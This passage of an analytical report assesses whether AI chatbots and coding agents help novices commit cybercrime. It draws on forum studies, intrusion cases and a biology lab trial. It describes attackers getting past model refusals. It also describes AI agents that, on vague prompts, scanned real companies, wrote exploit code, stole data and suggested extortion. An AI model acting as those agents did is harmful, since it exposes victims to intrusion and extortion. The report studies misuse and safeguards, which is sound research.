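Many beginners asked for free access to Dark AI products, and long threads speculated about the future of AI crime. But Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of anything people had achieved with the products. Reviewers often called them not particularly useful and complained that they produced no usable code without a lot of expert guidance. In conversations that users pasted into their posts, the chatbots discussed crime, but mostly in general terms. The researchers saw no significant evidence of novices learning to hack from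 Dark AI or building working tools with it.

The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". (The researchers reworded all posts to protect the people who wrote them.) Discussion of Dark AI declined after early 2024, and users turned their attention to mainstream chatbots.

This poor record is weaker evidence against chatbot advice than it may seem, because the products were poor chatbots. The product whose developers made that admission ran on GPT-J, a small open model from 2021. A novice who learned nothing from it might have learned something from a leading model that answered the same questions.

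Users had more success with mainstream chatbots, mostly in ordinary programming. One user tried ten scripts from the internet for sorting emails, but none did quite what they needed. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Most such stories concerned legal jobs or hobbies, and many came from people who could already program. A common view on the forums was that users must know enough to spot the AI's mistakes. Without a basic understanding of code, one user warned, "you won't know what part of the code broke". The novice with the one-line error at the start of this report has the same problem.

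Beginners who posted their attempts to make criminal tools with AI were often mocked. In reply to one beginner's tutorial, an experienced user wrote that a threat analyst would celebrate if malware developers worked like this. Such replies show what skilled users think of AI-assisted beginners, but they may also discourage other beginners from posting, including some whose attempts worked.

For attacks, people mostly relied on ready-made scripts, which developers sell or give away once they have become less effective. These scripts set a high baseline for judging whether AI helps, because other people have already tested them and the seller or other forum members may help with problems. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, novices probably got further with AI-written code than with the internet alone, but they presumably could not ask a criminal forum for help.

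*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* also changed its description of the effect on skilled users between versions. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version says that criminals were not widely using AI "as a skill multiplier" for the coding specific to cybercrime. The later revision instead says that they were not widely using it to overcome skill barriers, and its discussion describes the tools largely as skill multipliers for people who already have skill. The forum evidence therefore suggests that AI mainly helps skilled people, while the RAND trial gave limited evidence that it helps novices catch up.

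The RAND results and the forum evidence could both be right, because RAND measured whether people could complete a prepared exercise in a day, while many forum users wanted software that would keep working for months. The forum evidence also depends on people's opinions of their own productivity, which can be badly wrong. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it.

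### Learning from other hackers

Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot can replace the way people usually become hackers. They draw on social learning theory. As Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) summarise it in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, people are more likely to commit crimes if they associate with others who commit and approve of crime. Script kiddies have long learned from more established hackers, much as apprentices do.

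According to the Cambridge study, new users value company and belonging as much as knowledge. One user objected to AI-written posts, saying "I come here for human interaction". The researchers think much of the talk about Dark AI was a social activity. Newcomers can act like hackers by trying an illicit chatbot or installing an operating system that hackers use, without committing much crime.

Even a perfect explanation of an attack may give a beginner only part of what a forum offers. Aguirre and colleagues thought chatbots might have kept some of RAND's novices motivated. Forum members can already get encouragement from one another, so a chatbot may add less for them than for someone working alone.

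People who join forums are probably more sociable than those who don't. A beginner who is happy to learn from a chatbot has little reason to join, so a study of forums would tend to miss the people for whom chatbots matter most. Forum users complained of falling traffic, which some blamed on Google's AI summaries. This is poor evidence that chatbots have drawn beginners away, because the forums had been losing users since their best years in the early to mid-2010s. Interviews with people who learned alone would be more informative. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing members of the forum communities, and suggest that future studies also look at people outside the traditional cybercrime scene.

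### Why more skill would not help most cybercriminals much

The researchers' other explanation is that technical skill was not the main limit on most cybercrime. Criminal tools used to be hard to operate, so sellers began helping customers set them up. Sellers later found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the result as a service. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can now pay someone else to do it. Some groups specialise in breaking into systems, and others rent out networks of infected computers.

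The buyer still has to find customers, get paid, move the money and avoid bans from online platforms. Hughes and colleagues think this dull work limits most criminal businesses more than programming does. The two men who breached Uber in 2016, for example, hired a programmer and then ran short of time.

This would also explain where AI caught on. Forum users adopted it to fill websites with text that earned advertising money, to run social media bots and to carry out some romance scams. These businesses already relied on automation and earned little from each page or message. Others used ChatGPT to write e-books for sale. Small schemes of this kind often made only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

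A novice who can buy an attack can do harm without being able to carry one out, and chatbot advice adds little to that. But many beginners have no money or contacts, and sellers offer only profitable attacks. CrimeBB also includes much fraud and advertising spam, which don't require finding a way through a company's network. The claim that skill matters little is therefore better supported for cybercrime as a whole than for intrusions.

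AI could also help unskilled attackers by making targets weaker. *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a University of Edinburgh statement about the study, tells industry "don't panic yet" but warns about companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill.

### Safeguards as friction

In the first years after ChatGPT's release, forum users reported some success in getting mainstream chatbots to answer forbidden requests. Hughes and colleagues found that users were widely frustrated from late 2024 onward. Methods for getting around the restrictions were hard to find, and most stopped working within a week. Models with fewer restrictions were available, but users found them slower and less capable.

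The researchers call this compelling evidence that safeguards work as friction. A determined person can still get past them, but the extra time and cost discourage beginners and make large operations harder to build. This conclusion somewhat surprised the researchers, whose paper is otherwise critical of the AI industry.

Prices may be another measure of how well safeguards are working, and the researchers suggest tracking them. In 2023, one group was charging a dollar per picture to make fake nude images of women. Customers who pay for this presumably can't easily do it themselves. Prices would be only a rough guide, because they also depend on demand and on competition between sellers.

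As with the refusals in the RAND trial, effective safeguards make it harder to tell whether execution is the obstacle. Forum users could generally choose between a capable model that often refused and a much weaker one that complied, so their experience is little evidence of how far they would get with a capable model that rarely refused.

### Claude's spread in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and chose 575 of them to read closely. The main change was that, starting in January, forum users adopted Claude for vibe coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and much less to write attack code.

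Newcomers continued to complain that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI tools, and the researchers conclude that only skilled people were using them effectively. Complaints about code that had become hard to maintain were also much more common than before. A typical poster announced a finished project made with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. For these people, at least, the obstacle was now finding buyers rather than programming, as one would expect if skill was never the main limit.

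Forum users sometimes discussed AI agents, but mostly for running bots and routine administration. Yet by June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues' agent had solved RAND's challenges. Either forum users had not caught up with what agents could do, or those who had were not writing about it.

The findings for 2026 are less reliable than the earlier ones. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had already found that selecting threads this way exaggerates how common vibe coding is. However, a separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the increase itself is probably real.

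### Other studies of the forums

The first research on criminal chatbots looked at the products. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 illicit services in 2023. A typical seller took a public model, or one without safeguards, and added a simple interface. Customers paid for access and used it to produce malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. The 212 services relied on eight underlying models, so they differed mostly in how they were packaged. The researchers got access to some of the services and found that these could produce basic attack code. This does not show that a novice could use the output to break in.

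Dupont and colleagues studied conversations from January to July 2025. A commercial search tool returned 12,707 threads, of which they judged 163 relevant. These contained 2,264 messages from 21 forums. Nearly half the threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which vet new members or require an invitation, so the study covers some of the closed communities missing from the Cambridge sample.

Its findings are similar. Users mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but 21 came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or repackaged chatbots. One wrote that good malware still took advanced knowledge and that AI had given beginners "the false impression" that they could write whatever they wanted. Another, on a French forum, worried about beginners who barely know how to code getting hold of such powerful tools, but gave no example of a beginner who had succeeded.

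Dupont and colleagues conclude that in early 2025 criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont predicts that fraudsters will profit from AI sooner than malware writers will.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, November 2026) covers about 373,000 posts and comments, up to January 2026, from nine communities concerned with fraud on Dread, a large dark-web forum. Mentions of AI became roughly 20 times as frequent after the release of ChatGPT, but only 1,102 of the posts and comments (0.3%) mentioned it. The hacking community accounted for 62% of these, and only eight came from the communities devoted to defrauding banks and laundering the proceeds.

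Those two communities are small, which explains part of the difference. But if people had mentioned AI equally often everywhere, the two would have had about 52 mentions instead of eight, which suggests that people discussed AI mainly while learning and making tools. Sundriyal and colleagues think their results only partly support the idea that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. They can't tell whether AI was of little use in the later stages, had not yet spread to them, or was used by fraudsters who kept quiet about it.

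Security companies report more criminal interest in AI. In *Infosecurity Europe*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. By contrast, none of the 11 AI topics that Hughes and colleagues followed up to December 2025 produced more than 100 threads in any month.

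The figures measure different things. A company that counts messages in chat channels will get much higher numbers than researchers who count forum threads, especially if sellers repeat the same advertisement. The Cambridge figure is also too low, because the software failed to assign many threads to any topic, including 44% of those in six forum sections known to be about AI. But even an accurate count of 22 million discussions would measure only interest, which Hughes and colleagues agree was plentiful. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to emphasise the threat.

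Some of the newer reports are harder to reconcile with the Cambridge study. Hughes and colleagues saw little sharing of prompts except for those meant to get around safeguards. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes criminals exchanging prompts, tools and access to AI in October 2026, though mainly to expand existing kinds of fraud. Dark AI has not disappeared either. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) reports on an uncensored dark-web chatbot that researchers first identified in 2025. The security company Sophos also analysed underground forums and, like the academics, found hackers worried that AI would take their work, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*.

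### Whether successful beginners would post

All the academic studies infer something from what people did not write. The reliability of such inferences depends partly on how much the researchers read. If one in a thousand of the 97,895 threads described a beginner's success with AI, there would be about 98 such threads, and a representative sample of 20,000 would contain about 20. A careful reader would be unlikely to miss them all, so the study is good evidence that few novices on these forums reported success.

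The scarcity of success stories on the forums is much weaker evidence that few novices succeeded. Suppose 500 novices carried out their first intrusion with a chatbot's help, and one in 50 described it in a thread in the archive, making ten threads. Someone who read 20,000 threads, a random fifth of the archive, would expect to find two of the ten and would have about a 10% chance of missing them all. A reader who found only two could easily conclude that there was no significant evidence of novices succeeding this way.

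Successful criminals have good reason to keep quiet, because a method may stop working once others copy it and because police and security companies read the forums. Dupont and colleagues list withheld knowledge as a limitation of their study. Most forum users also stop posting before anyone can see whether they succeeded. Sundriyal and colleagues found that, on Dread, the 91% of accounts active in only one or two stages of fraud typically posted twice, within a single day.

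Hughes and colleagues reply that individuals may keep quiet, but a working method would still become visible because someone would sell it, write a guide or offer to adapt it for customers, as has happened with earlier criminal tools. AI is such a popular subject that anyone who could prove a method worked would gain status, and sellers would advertise it. Where AI proved useful, as in spam and social media bots, users discussed it at length.

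This argument is good for tools and repeatable methods. It is less convincing for advice, because a novice who gets past an error with a chatbot's help has nothing to sell. The answer fits one machine, and everyone else can ask the same chatbot. The researchers saw something similar with simple bots, which were so easy to get that no market for them developed. When users asked for one, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

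Discussion of a tool can also decline either because it disappointed people or because it works and they no longer need to discuss it. The researchers treat the fading interest in Dark AI as a sign of disappointment. But discussion of using AI to write articles also declined after an early peak, and they suggest that this happened because the methods had started to work. Users had shared their successes with AI-written articles before that decline, while no such reports appeared before interest in Dark AI faded. This difference supports the researchers' reading, assuming that the first people to succeed with Dark AI would have been willing to say so.

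Discussion may also have moved from the forums to other platforms. Sandle (2026) reports in *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* that criminals are increasingly turning to the messaging service Telegram, partly because of pressure from the police. Hughes and colleagues accept that Discord, Telegram and YouTube may have taken over from some forums, but expect any major advance to spread back to the forums, which are still large markets. That spread takes time, and their data end in July 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. In late November, Sandle (2026) described growing criminal use of AI tools that test networks for weaknesses in *AI-powered hacking tools are becoming a new weapon for cybercriminals*. The absence of such tools from forums in 2025 is therefore poor evidence about how much beginners use them now.

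Unlike forum posts, records of what attackers typed don't depend on who chooses to post. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompts that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers, where they were running tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Such logs can include failures and successes that attackers would not post about, but they cover only attackers whose computers the researchers could see into.

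## Real intrusions by people with little skill

The fullest record of a low-skill attacker using AI comes from a server he had broken into and used to run his agents. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to OALABS, a malware research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. The files included the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning, so the researchers could see which parts of the work he did and which parts the models did.

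The hacker chose the targets but did little of the technical work, which Claude carried out as an agent. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes his prompts as vague and full of typos. A typical one was "recon this", an instruction to gather information about a target. Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote exploit code, checked that it had access and collected data. After each success, it drafted a report on how it had got in and what the data might be worth.

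His unaided ability is harder to judge. He had Claude installations that were stolen, including one from a software developer's server, and breaking into servers to steal software usually takes some skill. But OALABS found that Claude had also taken part in the theft from the developer. No session shows him working without an agent, so the case for calling him unskilled rests on how he wrote and the mistakes he made.

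Those serious mistakes included asking Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes him as still a newbie.

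He may also have failed to make any money. He asked the agents how to profit from the stolen data, and they eventually suggested options including extortion and selling access. Help Net Security reports that the logs contain no confirmation that he succeeded. That is fairly weak evidence of failure, since he could have sold the data without mentioning it to an agent. But if he did fail, he had the same trouble finding buyers that many forum users complained of.

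Safeguards did little to stop him. Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine policy refusals in all those sessions and GPT-5.2-Codex produced one, and he got past most of them. According to OALABS, both models were at least a generation behind the best available at the time.

In RAND's test of Claude Code, researchers operated the agent on prepared targets. In this case, a man with little apparent skill attacked real companies and got into at least 14. His success rate is unknown because we can't tell from the number of sessions how many companies he tried. Fourteen intrusions would be a 10% success rate if he tried 140 companies, but only 1% if he tried 1,400.

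### More than 100 company websites

IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, for about $50 in tokens per attack. The tool and price match the records Sanabria discussed, so this is probably the same campaign. If so, 100 break-ins cost about $5,000 and took roughly 1,200 attempts at $4.17 each.

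When an AI agent carries out a complex intrusion, it may leave much the same traces whether an expert or a beginner started it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that the sophistication of an operation is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. An investigator who finds a skilled attack therefore can't tell from the skill alone whether the attacker was an expert or a novice.

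The operator did have to run agents against many targets and track the results. That takes some organisation, but the software was public, and somebody with modest skills could perhaps have managed it. Without prompts like those in the OALABS files, the campaign is good evidence of how little effort such attacks now take, but almost no evidence about novices.

### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

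Another attacker relied mainly on advice and code. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control the traffic entering and leaving a network, in more than 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is the account by Amazon's security team, which found the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server.

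The attacker got in through firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second authentication step. This didn't require exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. Chatbots wrote many of the attacker's scripts. They also produced detailed plans with instructions, time estimates and expected success rates, but the attacker had to carry out the plans.

Amazon's team rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but couldn't compile custom exploits, debug failed ones or find another way in when the usual approach didn't work. The commands in the AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a target differed from the plan. According to the attacker's notes, attacks repeatedly failed because the target had already installed the fix, had closed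 the necessary port or ran a version of the system without the flaw. The novice at the start of this report, who got a one-line error, faced much the same possible causes.

Among real intrusions, this case best supports the execution argument. The attacker had correct instructions and could ask for more. At one point, the attacker gave a chatbot the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining systems. Yet AWS reports that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest, most automated methods.

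The attacker still did a lot of damage. In several organisations, the attacker got into the system that manages everyone's accounts and copied complete databases of login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before they deploy ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand payment. When one network was too well defended, the attacker moved on to another. On a badly run network, a single reused password may be enough to complete several steps of an attack at once.

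How much AI contributed to this is uncertain. Trying common passwords on thousands of devices is an old technique, and novices could already do it with ready-made tools. Amazon's team thinks an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled group. That may be right, but much of the gain the team describes is in speed and scale, which Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. The clearest sign of new ability is the large collection of custom scripts, which the attacker probably could not have written alone, although they often broke in unusual conditions.

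### Malware written to order

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware and advertised it on criminal forums from January 2025. Prices ranged from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from security software. Anthropic thinks the seller could not have written the encryption or the methods for avoiding detection, or fixed problems, without Claude.

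If that is correct, the seller got past the obstacle that stopped the firewall attacker. One explanation is that writing a program with a chatbot is easier than attacking a network with one. A developer can run the code at home, paste back the errors and try again as often as necessary. Nobody is watching, and the computer doesn't change between attempts. The firewall attacker had to debug on other people's machines, where a failure might have several causes that the attacker couldn't see.

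The seller also left the most difficult part to customers, who would still have to get the ransomware into a victim's network and collect the money. The case shows that a person with little skill could make ransomware and offer it for sale, but Anthropic gives no figures for buyers or victims, so we can't tell from it how much harm the ransomware did.

Anthropic's judgement of the seller's ability is hard to check. A person who relies on Claude might still be able to manage without it. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still left most of the programming to Claude. In a separate case, North Korean workers got remote jobs under false identities, and Anthropic published reconstructed examples of their very basic questions, such as how to check whether a programming language was installed. For the ransomware seller,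 Anthropic published advertisements but no such questions.

The prompts that Cisco Talos recovered are better evidence of what a novice can do with code an AI writes on request. Biasini describes someone who understood little about programming and got an AI to build a tool that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. The tool was basically finished when the model began to object, and after that the person had to argue with it over every change. Biasini found no record of a completed attack.

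The model's refusals were more effective in this case because the person lacked skill. A programmer can finish the work without the model after a refusal, but this person could only ask again. Safeguards may therefore hinder novices more than experts, even when the model refuses both equally often, as long as the novice's code keeps needing repairs.

Other novices in the Talos logs had similar trouble. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a pattern of novices struggling to get beyond making the tools for an attack. One operator with some security training, who still had to ask how to run generated code, got an AI to build and run a password-guessing program. The program tried around 1.9 million passwords without a successful login, and neither the AI nor the operator found a better approach.

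The most successful of the less skilled people in the logs was a French speaker who used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and source code. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the output contained data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Few records of real attacks include both the number of targets and the number of successes.

However, this person was probably not a novice. Axios accurately describes the hacker as a novice-to-intermediate software developer, but Biasini also rates the person as an intermediate operator who could assemble a huge list of targets and run a complicated attack from start to finish. The hacker relied on AI for the programming but already had much of the skill needed to carry out the attack.

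### Teenagers in Japan

Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who allegedly used ChatGPT to write attack programs. The largest case concerns Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), a 17-year-old from Osaka used a program he had made with ChatGPT's help to obtain about 7.25 million sets of membership data. He admitted the charges. *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* reports that in July 2026 police arrested a second person, who was also in high school at the time of the attack and denies parts of the allegations.

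That same month, police arrested a 15-year-old over attacks on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026) reports that he used ChatGPT to help create the program used in the attack, which cancelled about 46,000 accounts. The company had to suspend the service temporarily. Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* reports that he was self-taught and is suspected of getting into the company's servers repeatedly from November 2025.

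These attacks caused real harm, and in both the chatbot supplied code that a person then had to use. The suspects' ages don't prove that they were novices, because teenagers can be good hackers. The seven-figure haul from Kaikatsu Club might suggest as much, and the 17-year-old told investigators that he found it fun to look for vulnerabilities. He may have found the weakness himself and used ChatGPT only to save time on the program. The police accounts don't include the prompts, so we can't tell whether he did.

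AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports an earlier case in which three boys aged 14 to 16 allegedly used a program made with ChatGPT to get into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company, and create fraudulent contracts. They had bought other people's IDs and passwords online, so they did not need an exploit. The program mainly had to repeat a routine task. The boys therefore needed little of the skill that an intrusion usually takes.

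### How investigators judge skill

In nearly all these cases, someone inferred the attacker's skill from files the attacker left behind. Vague prompts are a weak sign of inexperience, because an expert who trusts an agent may write them too. Basic questions and repeated failures are better signs. The firewall attacker's notes are the best evidence of this kind, because they record specific attempts and why they failed.

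Working alone is not evidence of low skill either. Anthropic argues that AI has turned low-level activists into threats on the scale of well-resourced hacking groups. Its example is a lone French speaker who attacked European political parties and media in the spring of 2026 and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. But this person had built a custom scanner and used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for running websites, so they may already have been a capable programmer. Anthropic's report also describes a Chinese espionage group in which two operators were undergraduates, but both were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company.

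Careless attackers are also much more likely to end up in a report. The OALABS, Amazon and Talos evidence all comes from people who failed to protect their files. Suppose 200 unskilled and 800 skilled attackers use AI. If 10% of the unskilled attackers and 1% of the skilled ones expose their records, researchers will find 20 unskilled attackers and 8 skilled ones. Unskilled people would then make up 71% of the known cases but only 20% of the attackers. We would therefore expect to read many reports about unskilled attackers even if they were a small minority.

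The same records leave out most of the people who failed. If a novice asks a chatbot about an attack, can't get the exploit to work and gives up, there is no victim and no investigation. Chatbot companies could look for such people in their logs, but their reports concentrate on serious cases. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical of misuse.

People who use AI only for advice are probably missing from intrusion records too. The Talos prompts survived because coding tools save their histories as files. A conversation in a browser would usually leave less behind, and an attacker who read an explanation and typed the commands himself might leave no sign of AI. Every case above involved code or an agent. This could mean that advice alone rarely gets a novice into a real network, or that investigators rarely find out when it does. Intrusion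 records are therefore much better evidence about agents than about the advice that the RAND trial tested.

None of the investigators could observe what the attacker would have done without AI. Anthropic judges how much AI helped by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, which is reasonable, but it has no comparison group. The Japanese teenagers and the firewall attacker used fairly simple methods, so how much AI helped them depends on how well they would have found and used existing tools without it.

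Most of these investigators also have something to gain from alarming findings. Cisco sells security products, and Amazon's post recommends the company's own security services. Anthropic's reports promote the power of its models and its vigilance in policing them. Check Point Research, itself part of a security company, notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's November 2025 account of a Chinese spying campaign because it included no technical indicators. Such indicators, for instance the addresses of servers used in an attack, let outsiders confirm that the attack happened, but not how skilled the attacker was.

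OALABS has a different interest, since one of its researchers complains in the report that safeguards hinder his own work and argues against tightening them. But findings that go against an investigator's interest are easier to believe. Amazon's team, for example, emphasised that the attacker failed against well-defended systems and that basic precautions would have worked, when it could have told a more frightening story.

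### The rise in attacks since September 2026

In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would help novice criminals by lowering the barrier to entry (*Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*). On 24 November 2026, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that people had attacked organisations in several sectors using agent software built for authorised security testing. They combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

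Three weeks earlier, the agency had sounded less certain that attacks were increasing. When it launched its annual review on 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the review covers the year to the end of August, before the rise began. The attacks reported on 24 November also used familiar weaknesses, so they could increase even if attackers exploited the new discoveries no more often than before.

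The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But a typical attacker is more skilled than a novice, so software that only repeats what a competent criminal already does could still be a large gain for someone who could not do it before. The agency also described the tools as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures and cost little to run.

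Attacks can increase because there are more attackers or because the same attackers make more attempts. For example, if 1,000 people each make four attempts a month, the total of 4,000 would double if another 1,000 similar people joined them or if the original 1,000 each made eight attempts. The advantages on the NCSC's list fit the second explanation at least as well as the first, since speed and low cost help anyone who already attacks companies. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know how many people were responsible and what they had been able to do before.

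The users seem to vary in skill. Artex is the agent tool that the NCSC has seen most often. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, and it was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, Martin writes. State-sponsored groups are not novices, so at least some of the activity comes from people who were capable attackers without AI.

In *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by then. It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. These predictions could all come true with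 no increase in the number of successful novices, or with a large one, since an unskilled person who had bought or copied the tools could carry out a ransomware attack.

The NCSC describes the agents' activity as noisy and easy to detect, and says that standard precautions would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But it warns that later versions of the software may put more emphasis on stealth.

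## Biology trials of the same question

Biosecurity researchers, who work to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks of disease, similarly ask whether a chatbot could bring a novice much closer to making a dangerous virus or would only leave the novice better informed. Scientists publish their methods, so anyone can read the instructions for much laboratory work, but few people have the practical skill to follow them.

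Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down or teach. In a laboratory, it includes a steady hand and the judgement to see why an experiment is failing.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people exaggerate the obstacle of tacit knowledge by lumping easy and difficult skills together. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months, and learn to diagnose an undocumented failure in years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the easier skills. As evidence, they cite the more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related subjects that American universities awarded in 2022. But those students had teachers, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a person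 would learn alone with a chatbot.

Researchers had reason to worry about AI models' results on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares such scores to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well somebody drives.

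### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested the practical side directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

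All participants first had four hours of training in using chatbots. The task instructions gave goals but no methods, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the results than in the RAND trial.

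The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks out of five: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three-quarters of the time.

The table gives the results for each task. The last column shows the gain from AI in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

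| Task | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% | 4 (−9 to 17) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 14 (−2 to 28) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 4 (−6 to 13) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1 (−10 to 7)** |

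The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The result for growing cells came close, with a p-value of 0.059. That test was only for a benefit from AI, and testing for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled the p-value. If AI had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of a p-value this low on at least one of the five tasks.

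Other results for the same task make a real benefit more likely. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group, a significant difference. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That difference was also significant, but a comparison limited to people who kept coming is less reliable than one that includes everyone.

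Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect was positive at 86%. For the core tasks, the modeled ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), but the ratio of raw completion rates was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62).

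These estimates differ in direction because the raw ratio depends on nine successful people, while the model also uses data from the many more who completed single tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the completion rates almost equal. The model's estimate is probably the better guide to how much AI helped, as long as its assumption that the tasks have something in common is roughly right. Its range includes both the possibility that AI modestly hindered people and the possibility that it helped them substantially.

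The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people completed the step with AI than without it in every case except the last step of the DNA task. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the steps are not independent. If AI only persuades more people to start a task, the AI group may also lead at every later step. The AI group did start tasks more often, which resembles the onboarding effect in the RAND trial.

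### Bad advice and unskilled hands

A lack of hands-on skill may not fully explain the completion rate of about 6% in both groups. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared transcripts with laboratory notebooks and found that many participants had made mistakes that no amount of manual skill could repair. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which requires only a computer, before starting the practical work.

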